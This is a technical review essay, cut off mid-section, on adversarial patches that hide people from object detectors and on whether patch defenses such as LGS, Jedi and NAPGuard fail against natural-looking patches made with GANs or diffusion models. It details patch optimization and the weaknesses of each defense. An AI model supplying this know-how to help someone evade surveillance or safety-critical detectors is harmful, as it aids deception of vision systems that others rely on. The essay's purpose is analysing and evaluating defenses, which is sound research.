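# Do Defenses Against Adversarial Patches Hold When the Patch Looks Natural?

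## Adversarial patches and the kinds of defense against them

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make a vision model fail. The attacker usually prints it on a sticker, a sheet of cardboard or a T-shirt and brings it into the scene, so they don't need to tamper with the camera or the software behind it.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) give the best-known early example in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labeled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, VGG16 changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

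Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to notice, so the attacker needed access to the picture. Brown and colleagues instead limited the area that could change and let the pixels inside it change by any amount. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the attacked image as x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ, where x is the original image, p is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, δ holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

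One patch can work on many images because the attacker trains it on many. At each step the attacker pastes the current patch onto a random photograph at a random location, rotation and size, computes how each patch pixel affects the probability of the target label, and changes the pixels to raise that probability. In Brown and colleagues' notation, the finished patch maximizes E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))], where p now stands for the patch, ŷ is the target label, A is the pasting operation, and the average is taken over images x, locations l and transformations t. A patch that worked only against one particular background would have a low average.

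The reason such patterns exist is less settled. Brown and colleagues argue that because a training photograph may contain several things but carries only one label, the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often than the patch did. Sharma and colleagues regard the salience account as refuted, and contrast Brown's patch with LaVAN, a later, smaller patch of similar strength.

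Brown and colleagues also disguised their patch by making it resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. This was a forerunner of the naturalistic patch, an adversarial patch constrained to look like an ordinary picture, now usually by an image generator. Attackers optimize an unconstrained patch pixel by pixel, without regard for how it looks.

### Hiding from an object detector

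A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while an object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. Patches made for classifiers usually fail on object detectors because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, the detector generates many candidate boxes and the attacker has to spoil all the ones that cover the target. A single very salient item can be enough to mislead a classifier. Movement makes the attack harder still. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) note that a car approaching a stop sign films it at changing distances and angles, and that an attack has to work on most of those frames to be useful.

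Zhao and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make an object detector miss an object, from appearing attacks, which make it report a nonexistent object of a kind the attacker chose. Work on naturalistic patches has mostly focused on hiding people.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made an early patch of this sort, a square about 40 cm wide for a person to hold in front of the body. Their target, YOLOv2, gives every candidate box an "objectness" score (how likely it is that the box contains anything) and a score for each class. Patches trained to lower the class score tended to make YOLOv2 label the person as something else, in one case a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone worked best. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, that patch cut the share of people YOLOv2 detected from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise, which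 controls for the effect of covering part of the person, cut it only to 87.14%.

Hiding attacks continue to attract public interest. In August 2026, TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) described a car wrapped in a pattern meant to confuse a license-plate camera. The wrap was not a naturalistic patch, since it looked to people like an unusual design rather than an ordinary picture. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera kept detecting the car until the wrap also covered the windows.

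### What the attacker knows, and how to score the result

Results like these mean little without a threat model, which states the limits on the patches' size, number, shape and location, and on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute gradients through it, as Thys and colleagues did. A black-box attacker doesn't know the structure or parameters, and may train the patch on other models in the hope that it also works on the target.

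The term "white-box" is ambiguous when an object detector has a defense, because an attacker may know everything about the detector and nothing about the patch finder, the part of the defense that locates a suspected patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far, with 13 attacks, 11 object detectors and 11 defenses. The attackers in its main tests are white-box in this limited sense. Separate tests use adaptive attacks, whose designers also know the defense.

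Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. A prediction commonly counts as correct when its IoU exceeds 0.5. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines precision as the share of predicted boxes that are correct and recall as the share of real objects found. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. "AP@0.5" is AP calculated with the 0.5 IoU threshold, and "person AP" is the AP for finding people.

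Suppose a photograph shows four people, each holding a patch, and the object detector returns three boxes:

- The most confident box fits the first person.
- The next is the right size but sits half a width to one side of the second person. The overlap is half a box and the union is one and a half, so the IoU is 1/3 and the box counts as false.
- The last box fits the third person. The fourth person gets no box.

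Going down that list, precision is 1 when recall reaches 1/4 and 2/3 when recall reaches 2/4, and recall rises no further. The area is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3, or about 0.42, for a person AP of 42. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they interpolate the curve.)

Object detectors with the same AP can fail in very different ways. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, constructed three sets of detections that all have an AP of 50. In one, the detector finds half the objects and makes no false boxes. In another, it finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box each time. Someone trying to walk past a camera unnoticed might succeed in the first case but not in the second.

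AP also depends on which boxes count as the truth. Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on the unpatched photographs and used its boxes as the reference. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) follows the same convention. The clean score is then 100 by construction, and AP measures the change the patch causes, leaving out mistakes the object detector already made.

Many papers also report attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. Against a hiding attack, the defender wants a high person AP and a low attack success rate.

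### Four kinds of defense

Zheng and colleagues divide defenses into empirical ones, which are supported by tests against particular attacks, and certified ones, which are supported by a proof. *IPG* (2025) divides them into certified defense, detection and removal, and robust training. To examine how a patch's appearance affects these defenses, it helps to split detection and removal into two groups, based on what the method relies on to find the patch.

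One kind of defense looks for anomalies in the image signal. For example, local gradients smoothing (LGS) smooths regions where neighboring pixels differ sharply. A second kind learns from examples what patches or clean images look like, then flags regions that resemble patches or differ from clean images. In adversarial training, the developer trains the vision model itself on attacked images until it resists them, so no separate step is needed to find the patch. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this approach to object detectors. Certified defenses prove that no patch within a stated threat model can change the result on a given image. Many of them, including *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026), work by masking parts of the image.

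The defenses that look for signal anomalies and those that learn from examples are both detection-based. They locate a suspected patch and then cover, blur or repaint it, so they fail when they don't locate the patch. Adversarial training and certified defenses avoid this weakness but have others. *IPG* warns that adversarial training may protect a model only against patches like those it met in training, and Zheng and colleagues note that certified defenses need the size and number of patches fixed in advance. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) says that no single mechanism handles every attack in image classification, and nothing in the literature on object detectors suggests that they are any better defended.

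### The argument from natural looks

The case against detection-based defenses can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Detection-based defenses find a patch because it looks abnormal.
2. A generative prior, meaning a pretrained image generator used to restrict the patch to images the generator can produce, removes the abnormality.
3. A patch that the defense does not find does its harm.

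Therefore detection-based defenses fail against naturalistic patches.

Versions of this argument appear in papers that introduce new attacks. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid et al. (2023) state the second premise almost outright. They say that naturalistic patches evade detection mechanisms better than noise does because the patches match the object detector's data distribution.

Lin and colleagues tested Segment and Complete (SAC), which uses a trained network to outline the patch and then removes it, by measuring YOLOv2's average precision (AP) with and without the defense. SAC raised AP from 2.68 to 24.53 against the unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues, and from 12.06 to 16.32 against a patch made with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Against their own patch, made with a diffusion model, AP stayed at 11.62. They conclude that their patches are "natural enough to fail SAC".

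Their next sentence gives a different explanation, that SAC may have failed because its developers trained it on noise patches. If so, retraining it on natural-looking patches might fix it, whereas more training would not help much if natural looks defeat patch finders in general. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. SAC also left AP below 25 against the unconstrained patch, a poor result for a defense built for that kind of patch.

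The first premise is vague about what counts as abnormal. A patch could stand out because it has sharp pixel changes, because it resembles known patches, or because it is unlike anything in clean photographs, and a generator might remove one of these signs but leave the others. Zheng and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in much of the literature, that high frequencies (the fine, rapid variation in an image) reveal a patch.

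As for the second premise, the usual evidence that a patch looks natural comes from human ratings. Lin and colleagues asked 114 participants to rate patches as natural or unnatural. Their diffusion patches received 69.29% "natural" votes, compared with 2.63% for the patch of Thys and colleagues and 99.99% for real photographs. But a patch finder does not measure how natural a patch looks to people, and it may detect traces that no participant would notice.

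The third premise may be the weakest of the three. Sharma and colleagues report that the more attackers disguise a patch, the less effective it becomes, because strong attacks need large pixel changes with few constraints. They also cite conflicting work in which a generator improved both a patch's appearance and its strength. In Lin and colleagues' SAC test, the undetected patch clearly did harm. But if a disguise weakens a patch enough, the patch can evade the defense and still fail to hide anyone.

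Whether the conclusion is true also depends on what it means for a defense to hold. It could mean that the defense finds the patch, which researchers score with patch AP or with the overlap between the suspected region and the real one. It could also mean that the object detector still finds the person, which is presumably what a camera's owner cares about and is measured by person AP and attack success rate. A defense can meet either standard and fail the other. The defense may miss a weak patch while the detector still finds the person. In physical tests, Zheng and colleagues saw one defense, PAD, remove patches but also mistake people for patches, which led the object detector to make wrong predictions.

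In the strictest sense, a defense holds if no permitted patch can succeed, whatever it looks like. Establishing this takes a proof rather than tests, because an attacker may use a patch that nobody has tested. The proof applies only to the images it covers and the threat model it assumes, so it gives no guarantee against a patch larger than that model allows.

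## What an image generator changes in a patch

The argument that natural-looking patches evade defenses assumes that an image generator removes whatever is abnormal about a patch. Looking at what the generator does during the attack helps test this assumption.

### Searching pixels and searching inputs

An attacker can separately adjust each of the 49,152 pixel values in an unconstrained color patch 128 pixels square. This usually produces a bright, garish pattern.

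Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, left the pixels to a GAN. A GAN's developers train two networks together. One turns random numbers into images and the other tries to tell those images from real ones. The attacker needs only the finished generator, G. Hu and colleagues mostly used BigGAN, which turns a list of 120 numbers (the latent vector, z) and a class label such as "dog" into an image 128 pixels square. The patch is then P = G(z), and the attacker chooses 120 numbers instead of 49,152. The search runs as follows:

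1. Draw z at random from a standard normal distribution, so that G(z) is an ordinary picture of a dog.
2. Paste the picture onto the clothing of the people in a batch of photographs.
3. Run the object detector. In each photograph, take the box with the highest product of objectness and "person" probability, and average those products over the batch.
4. Add a small penalty for differences between neighboring pixels, which keeps the patch smooth.
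5. Calculate how each number in z affects the total, change z to lower it, and go back to step 2.

The generator's weights never change. Optimizing pixels directly involves nearly the same loop, but the calculation stops at how each pixel affects the total loss. Hu and colleagues continue it back through the generator, G, to its input, z.

Restricting the patch to images that G can produce does not guarantee a natural picture. BigGAN's developers trained it on inputs from a standard normal distribution, where nearly all values lie between −4 and 4. Given values far outside that range, G still returns an image, but it may no longer look like a dog. Hu and colleagues therefore clip every element of z to lie between −τ and τ. Their default τ of 50 is a very loose limit. They also made five patches whose latent vectors had different maximum values and asked ten people to rank them by how natural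 they looked. The patches that looked less natural hid people better.

In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) found a similar problem with a smaller GAN they had trained on photographs of flowers. The longer they optimized the input, the darker the flower became.

Diffusion models offer another way to impose the constraint. Such a model learns to predict the noise added to real images, and it can then produce a new image by removing noise in steps. Lin and colleagues start with a picture that Stable Diffusion generates from a text prompt. In each round they mix the current patch P with random noise ε to get √ᾱ·P + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. They add noise up to about halfway along the model's noise schedule, remove it in three steps under the same prompt, paste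 the result onto people, and pass the gradient back through the denoising steps to update P. The noise obscures part of what the previous update added to the patch, and the denoiser replaces that part with content that fits the prompt.

When Lin and colleagues stopped using the prompt after the initial picture, the patch lost its natural appearance and became barely more effective. Person AP on YOLOv4-tiny, a small object detector, was 8.21 without the prompt and 8.45 for a dog patch made with it, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

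Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, write their patch as P = D(M(Z)), where Z is the starting noise, M removes the noise and D decodes the result into pixels. They add a penalty that grows as the mean and variance of Z move away from those of a standard normal distribution, instead of clipping Z. An attacker can set the weight of the penalty, so the strength of this constraint is also adjustable.

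### Why the constraint cannot make the best patch stronger

Let L(P) be the average score that an object detector gives to people wearing patch P. The attacker wants L to be low. Every image G(z) is also an image that an attacker could have made pixel by pixel, so the patches G can produce are a subset of all patches. It follows that

min over all P of L(P) ≤ min over all z of L(G(z)).

The generator rules out some patches and adds none. A better generator may rule out fewer, but the inequality holds for any generator, as long as both attackers have the same patch size, resolution and target.

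The inequality concerns the best possible patch, and attackers have no reliable way to find it. Gradient descent through 49,152 pixel values can settle on a mediocre patch, and a search through 120 well-organized numbers might do better. This would explain why, in work cited by Sharma and colleagues, a generator improved both the look and the strength of a patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that a pretrained GAN produced realistic patches that worked about as well as conventional ones against YOLOv3.

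The inequality also doesn't cover patches trained against different detectors. Lin and colleagues trained one of their diffusion patches on Deformable DETR, and it cut that detector's person AP to 22.04. The unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues only cut it to 34.46, but that patch was trained to attack YOLOv2.

How much strength the attacker gives up depends on the generator. Against YOLOv4-tiny, Hu and colleagues lowered person AP to 8.67 with a BigGAN dog, but only to 34.34 at best with StyleGAN2 anime faces. They also tried training a patch to withstand many simulated distortions at once, including rotation, creases and blur. Under those distortions, the patch lowered person AP only from 63.37 to 60.44. They guess that the GAN's latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that survives all of them. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of GAN patches in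 general in *DAP*.

Hu and colleagues think some loss is unavoidable. Object detectors train on large collections of ordinary photographs and learn to ignore the variation in them, so a patch that resembles ordinary pictures has less to exploit. This is plausible, but it describes a tendency, and the subset argument does not depend on it.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a GAN and a patch together, so that the generator itself could change. One version kept producing recognizable flowers but attacked less well than a conventional patch. Another suppressed more of the nearby boxes, and its patch no longer looked like the flowers in the training set. (They judged these results mostly by eye, on single photographs.)

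The subset argument also applies to an object detector with a defense in front of it. The same inequality holds if L is the score that the whole system outputs. If some naturalistic patch gets past the defense, then some patch chosen without a generator does at least as well, because the naturalistic patch is itself one of the candidates. So an attacker who knows the defense has no reason to make the patch look natural except to fool people as well, and could also avoid notice in other ways, such as by making the patch very faint.

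In most tests where a defense stops an unconstrained patch but misses a naturalistic one, the attacker optimized neither patch against the defense, so the naturalistic patch escapes as a side effect of a constraint that researchers introduced for another purpose. Hu and colleagues, for instance, wanted a patch that would not make human observers suspicious.

### Two dog prints

When researchers call a patch "natural", they may have any of these properties in mind:

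- It looks natural to people.
- It has the statistics of clean images, which depends on the statistic. A patch may match clean photographs in its colors and differ from them in its fine texture.
- It escapes a given defense. This property belongs to the patch and the defense together, and a patch that escapes one defense may be easy for another to find.

Even human ratings of how natural a patch looks vary widely between surveys. In two surveys of 24 people each, Hu and colleagues' GAN patches received between 62.5% and 75% "natural" votes. In Lin and colleagues' survey, which used different participants and instructions, GAN patches made by the same method received 14.03%.

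Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that two T-shirt prints of what looks like the same Pomeranian could affect a person detector very differently if one came straight out of Stable Diffusion and the other went through their optimization. YOLOv4-tiny had a person AP of 63.84 with a generated picture they had not optimized, and 8.45 with their optimized dog.

An ordinary dog print seems to lower the object detector's score about as much as a plain gray square covering the same part of the person, so it is reasonable to call the print harmless in that sense. The score is 100 without a patch and 63.84 with the print. Hu and colleagues, using the same photographs and scoring, got 64.74 with the gray square.

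Both prints came from the same generator and look natural to people. A statistical test of whether an image could pass for a photograph of a dog might well accept both, while a test of whether a patch of clothing looks like plain fabric would reject both. The operator couldn't use either result to identify the adversarial print. That print's resemblance to the other also doesn't settle whether it escapes a given defense.

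If the operator wants to know who is attacking the system, a patch finder should flag only the adversarial patch. If the operator just wants the object detector to find people, flagging the harmless dog picture as well may be fine. Painting the dog gray replaces a picture that scored 63.84 with a square that scored 64.74, so detection gets no worse, although the figures come from different papers and the comparison is only approximate. The answer would change for a system that has to read what the finder might cover, such as a traffic sign, or if the finder flagged so readily that it began to cover people.

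The two dog images affect the same object detector differently, so their pixels must differ somewhere, and some calculation on the pixels can tell this pair apart. That calculation is of little use unless the same difference appears in patches made by other generators, with other prompts, and trained against other detectors. The premise about generators amounts to a claim that no such difference persists across these patches.

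The harmless dog print is also a good control. Without it, someone who measures a difference between a naturalistic patch and clean street photographs can't tell whether the difference comes from the adversarial optimization or just from the presence of a dog.

### High frequencies

One popular candidate for the missing trace is fine detail, which is carried by an image's high frequencies. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, separating these high frequencies from the low ones that carry broad areas of light and color.

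*NAPGuard*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, builds on earlier findings that the harmful part of an adversarial image lies mainly in its high frequencies. It assumes the same is true of patches, since they are a localized version of the same attack. This assumption isn't safe, because a patch can use large shapes and strong colors as well as faint changes.

Wu and colleagues compared the frequency content of clean images, images with the patch of Thys and colleagues, and images with a GAN patch. The three sets differed more in their high frequencies than in their low ones, and in the high frequencies the images with the GAN patch were closer to the clean images than those with the Thys patch were. Wu and colleagues conclude that naturalistic patches blend into their surroundings, and they built the training of their patch finder around this observation.

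Zheng and colleagues base their doubts about high frequencies on a comparison of patches from five attacks, in which they found little difference in high frequencies between the naturalistic patches and the others. They repeat the comparison in their supplementary material for patches trained on three object detectors, with the same result.

The two groups seem to have measured different things, which could explain the apparent contradiction. Wu and colleagues compare clean photographs with adversarial examples, which they define as photographs with the patch already applied. Zheng and colleagues describe their plots as frequency distributions of patches. Most of a photograph is background, and the patch affects its frequencies according to how much area it covers and how sharply its border stands out. A patch measured alone has no surroundings to blend into. Two patches could therefore have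 similar frequencies when measured separately, even if one stands out more on a shirt.

Wu and colleagues compare only one unconstrained attack with one naturalistic attack, so the difference could be specific to those two attacks. They also don't include a harmless print for comparison, and any picture with crisp edges would add high frequencies to a photograph.

Zheng and colleagues cover more attacks, but they plot histograms of the logarithm of magnitude (how strong each wave is), with one end labeled high frequency and the other low. Magnitude indicates frequency only roughly. Fine detail is usually weak in photographs, but a patch with strong fine detail would have large values at high frequencies, and the histogram would not distinguish them from large values at low frequencies.

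The smoothness penalty, which discourages differences between neighboring pixels, may account for part of Zheng and colleagues' result. Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use it with a generator, but Thys and colleagues use it without one, and Zheng and colleagues include it in their general formula for making patches. Because the penalty suppresses fine variation whether or not a patch comes from a generator, it would tend to make the high frequencies of both kinds of patch similar. In that case, the generator would account for little of the reduction in high frequencies.

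A better test would paste an unconstrained patch, an adversarial dog, a harmless dog and a gray square in the same place on the same photographs, and compare the frequencies inside each one with those of the surrounding clothing. Neither paper does this. Wu and colleagues may be right that GAN patches blend into photographs better than one well-known unconstrained patch, but they have not shown that defenses miss GAN patches because they blend in.

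### What the FID scores measure

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the "data distribution". They support this with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers normally use to measure how closely a generator's images resemble real ones.

To calculate FID, one feeds two sets of images to Inception, a pretrained image classifier, and records its internal response to each image as a list of 2,048 numbers. One then summarizes each set by the mean μ of its lists and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The distance is

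FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0, and a larger value means that the sets differ more.

Zheng and colleagues compare five kinds of patch with one another and with clean images. Two are naturalistic, one made with a GAN and the other with a diffusion model. The other three are AdvPatch, from Thys and colleagues; T-SEA, an attack designed to carry over to other object detectors; and TC-EGA, which produces a repeating texture. Zheng and colleagues report that the non-naturalistic patches lie close to one another and the naturalistic ones further away.

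The scores support this for two of the three object detectors in the supplementary material. Among patches trained on Faster R-CNN, the distances between the three non-naturalistic kinds range from 56.59 to 75.16, while the naturalistic ones are at least 148.76 from any of them. The gap is narrower for Deformable DETR, with distances of 61.36 to 97.15 within the non-naturalistic group and 106.64 to 137.49 between the groups.

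But patches can be far from other patches without being close to clean images. In a simplified case with one feature and the same spread in every set, FID is the squared difference between the means. If clean images have a mean of 0 and unconstrained patches have a mean of 3, naturalistic patches that matched clean images perfectly would have an FID of 9 from the unconstrained patches. Patches with a mean of 9 would have an FID of 36 from the unconstrained patches, so they would seem more "distinct", but their FID from clean images would be 81.

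The scores that bear on the premise are therefore the distances to clean images, which Zheng and colleagues print in the same charts and hardly discuss:

| Patch | Appearance | Trained on Deformable DETR | Trained on Faster R-CNN | Trained on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | not naturalistic | 94.26 | 101.96 | 68.49 |
| AdvPatch | not naturalistic | 102.35 | 91.39 | 100.63 |
| TC-EGA | not naturalistic | 111.22 | 126.98 | 199.20 |
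| GAN patch | naturalistic | 112.14 | 158.93 | 99.83 |
| Diffusion patch | naturalistic | 108.47 | 155.54 | 197.92 |

For each of these object detectors, the patch closest to clean images does not look natural. Both naturalistic patches are further from clean images than T-SEA is in all three columns, and for Faster R-CNN they are further away than all the other patches. If Zheng and colleagues interpret these scores correctly, the generator made the patches unlike earlier ones without giving them the statistics of clean images, and in some cases made them less like clean images too.

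It is unclear how far to trust the FID scores. For each of these attacks, Zheng and colleagues trained one patch per object detector, and they do not state whether they calculated FID on the patches alone or on whole photographs with patches applied.

If they used patches alone, each set may contain a single image. One image has no covariance, so at best the formula reduces to the squared distance between two lists of features. We could not learn much about a distribution by comparing one dog with one texture. The distance to "clean" would also depend on the subject of the picture, because a picture of an ordinary dog does not look much like a photograph of pedestrians.

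If the scores compare whole photographs, the sets are larger, with up to 1,000 images for each patch. That is still fewer than the 2,048 features, so the estimated covariance shows no variation in more than half of the possible directions. FID also tends to be too high on small samples, and even two random halves of the same collection have a distance above zero. Scores computed on whole photographs would also measure how much each patch alters a photograph, not whether the patch resembles a clean image.

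The measurements in the charts appear unstable. The diffusion patch's distance from clean images is 108.47 when trained on Deformable DETR and 197.92 when trained on YOLOv2. The GAN patch's distance ranges from 99.83 to 158.93. Changing the object detector that an attack targets can shift the score by more than the typical gap between naturalistic patches and the rest. It would help to know the distance between two patches made by the same attack against the same detector, or between clean photographs and the harmless dog, but Zheng and colleagues report neither.

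Zheng and colleagues point out that the TC-EGA patch trained on YOLOv2 is an exception to their pattern. It does not look natural, yet it is 162.65 from T-SEA and 142.21 from AdvPatch, and it is the furthest of the five from clean images. They report that it gets past two trained patch finders, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. With NAPGuard in place, person AP on YOLOv2 was lowest against TC-EGA, at 47.48, followed by 55.92 against the diffusion patch, 68.44 against AdvPatch and 72.87 against T-SEA. These scores partly reflect how strong each patch was to begin with.

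TC-EGA also shows that using a generator does not by itself make a patch look natural. Like Hu and colleagues' method, it optimizes the input of a fixed generator, but it first trains that generator for the attack instead of using one pretrained on ordinary pictures. A generator restricts a patch to the images it can produce, so the patch looks natural only if the generator produces natural pictures.

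The GAN patch trained on YOLOv2 is an exception in the other direction. Its distance is 90.49 from T-SEA and 96.71 from AdvPatch, so it is closer to both than TC-EGA is. If distance from familiar patches makes a patch hard to find, a finder trained on T-SEA and AdvPatch should do better against this GAN patch than against the one trained on Faster R-CNN, even though both show dogs.

Zheng and colleagues apply their explanation both to defenses that learn from patches and to those that learn from clean images, reasoning that both depend on the data distribution. But the two kinds depend on different distances. A finder trained on patches may miss a patch that is far from its training examples, while one trained on clean images should more easily detect a patch that is far from clean images, as most of the naturalistic patches are by these scores. The FID evidence, though weak, therefore favors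 an explanation based on unfamiliarity, as does the improvement Zheng and colleagues got by retraining finders on more varied patches.

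## Defenses that look for anomalies in the image signal

Signal-based defenses do not learn from example patches, so they cannot miss a new patch just because it is unfamiliar. They compute a statistic for each part of an image, such as how sharply neighboring pixels differ, and treat unusually high values as the sign of a patch. A naturalistic patch escapes them if its natural look lowers that statistic. A patch generator may well change pixel gradients and entropy, since these are properties of the picture itself. Saliency and internal activations instead describe the picture's effect on the vision model, and a patch may need a strong effect to work, whatever it looks like.

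### Pixel gradients

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the observation that the patches of their time packed sharp changes into a small area. Their defense, LGS, measures sharpness at each pixel as the gradient magnitude

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²),

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. LGS rescales these values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, which gives a map g. It cuts the map into overlapping blocks 15 pixels square and sets a block to zero unless its average exceeds 0.1. Then it multiplies the image by one minus a scaled version of what remains:

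T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg).

The factor λ is usually 2.3, and LGS clips λg between 0 and 1. Despite its name, LGS darkens suspicious pixels instead of blending them with their neighbors. In a block that passes the threshold, any pixel with g above 1/2.3, or about 0.43, turns black.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the gradient is the difference from the next pixel, and the gradients in the image already range from 0 to 1, so that rescaling changes nothing. Three blocks go through LGS:

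- In a smooth block, such as an evenly lit wall, brightness rises by 0.02 from each column to the next and stays the same from row to row. Every gradient is 0.02, the average is below 0.1, and LGS leaves the block alone.
- In a noisy block, the pixels alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 like a chessboard. Each differs from the next by 0.6 in both directions, so g = √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. Since 2.3 × 0.85 is more than 1, the whole block turns black.
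- In a softly textured block, the chessboard alternates between 0.45 and 0.55. Now g = √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, just over the threshold, and LGS multiplies each pixel by 1 − 2.3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.68.

Whether LGS alters the soft block depends on the rest of the scene, because LGS measures every gradient relative to the sharpest one in the image. If the photograph also contained a gradient of 1.41, the largest possible, g for the soft block would drop to 0.10 and LGS would leave the block unchanged.

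A natural look will often lower the gradients that LGS measures, since fur and petals tend to have gentler transitions than noise. But some natural-looking images, such as a picture of gravel, are full of sharp changes. A patch made without a generator can also have low gradients, because the smoothness penalty acts directly on the differences that LGS measures.

In the original tests, LGS worked well on patches that did not look natural. A LaVAN patch covering about 2% of the image cut the Inception v3 classifier's accuracy to 11.00%, and LGS raised it to 70.90%. The attackers in that test did not account for LGS, and later attackers who did so broke it.

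Gravel and foliage are also a problem for the defender. Even with the block threshold, LGS lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 75.61% to 71.05%. Reducing λ to 1.5 recovered 1.67 points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy against patches covering 4% of the image from 69.37% to 55.67%. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) measured a false alarm rate of 12.14% for LGS on clean ImageNet photographs and attributed it to natural features with dense gradients.

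### Local entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for unpredictability instead of sharpness. Their defense slides a window over the image and calculates the Shannon entropy inside it,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i. A window of one flat shade has an entropy of 0, and a window with 256 equally common levels has an entropy of 8 bits. Jedi keeps the windows above a threshold

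μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The first weight sets how cautious the defense is, and the second adapts the threshold to the image at hand.

Natural scenes contain high-entropy windows too, mostly along edges. These tend to be scattered, so Jedi discards isolated clusters. A small network (an autoencoder) trained to complete partial shapes then expands the remaining clusters into the outline of a patch, and Jedi paints over that area with content from around it. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that also raises an alarm if the repainting changes the classifier's answer.

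Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) treat entropy and gradients almost as two measures of the same thing, describing patches as high-entropy regions with many edges. Their edge-based patch finder reached an IoU above 88% on a selection of photographs with patches.

But the two statistics can rank the same blocks in opposite order. The noisy chessboard above has two brightness levels, each covering half the block, so its entropy is 1 bit. The smooth wall has 15 columns of different brightness, so its entropy is log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. LGS blackens the chessboard, but the wall is more suspicious by Jedi's measure. Entropy depends only on how often each brightness level occurs, not on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels inside a window can turn a dog's ear into noise without changing the entropy.

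So a natural look doesn't necessarily lower a patch's entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues suggest that a working patch may even require high entropy, because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area. They found that the mean entropy of adversarial patches was at least about 30% higher than that of random crops from natural photographs. When they trained a patch from a uniform image using Brown and colleagues' method, its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and approached that of random noise.

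Tarchoun and colleagues then tried to build a patch with low entropy. At intervals during training, they removed colors, replacing each with the most similar one left, until the entropy was under a limit. The patches partly evaded Jedi, but the attack success rate fell from 64% to 8%. This suggests that low-entropy patches are weak, although the experiment may understate what they can do. An entropy of 5 bits, the tightest limit tried, still allows 32 equally common shades in any arrangement, and the 8% comes from one fairly crude search of this enormous set of possible patches. Tarchoun and colleagues acknowledge that the link between entropy and patch strength still needs a theoretical proof.

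The evidence on how Jedi handles naturalistic patches is confusing. The Jedi paper reports that the defense handled GAN patches made with Hu and colleagues' method about as well as regular patches, while LGS did much worse. Jedi restored the correct detection in up to 76% of successful attacks. But the paper's localization results include a row that cites Hu and colleagues' patch on INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs of pedestrians. In that row, Jedi located only 38.80% of the patches (those where its mask had an IoU above 0.5), while LGS located 73.11%.

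The INRIA row may have the wrong label, because the description of the experiments pairs INRIA with the unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues. If the label is right, LGS found GAN patches almost twice as often as Jedi did, which is hard to reconcile with the text. If the patch was the unconstrained one, Jedi missed most copies of it outdoors, where the surroundings already have high entropy. The headline detection rate of 90% matches the average of the other three rows, 90.47%, and would drop to 77.55% with the INRIA row included.

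### Saliency

Saliency measures how strongly each part of an image influences the model's output. The simplest version is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels,

M_j(x) = ∂F_j(x)/∂x,

where F_j is the score for class j. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

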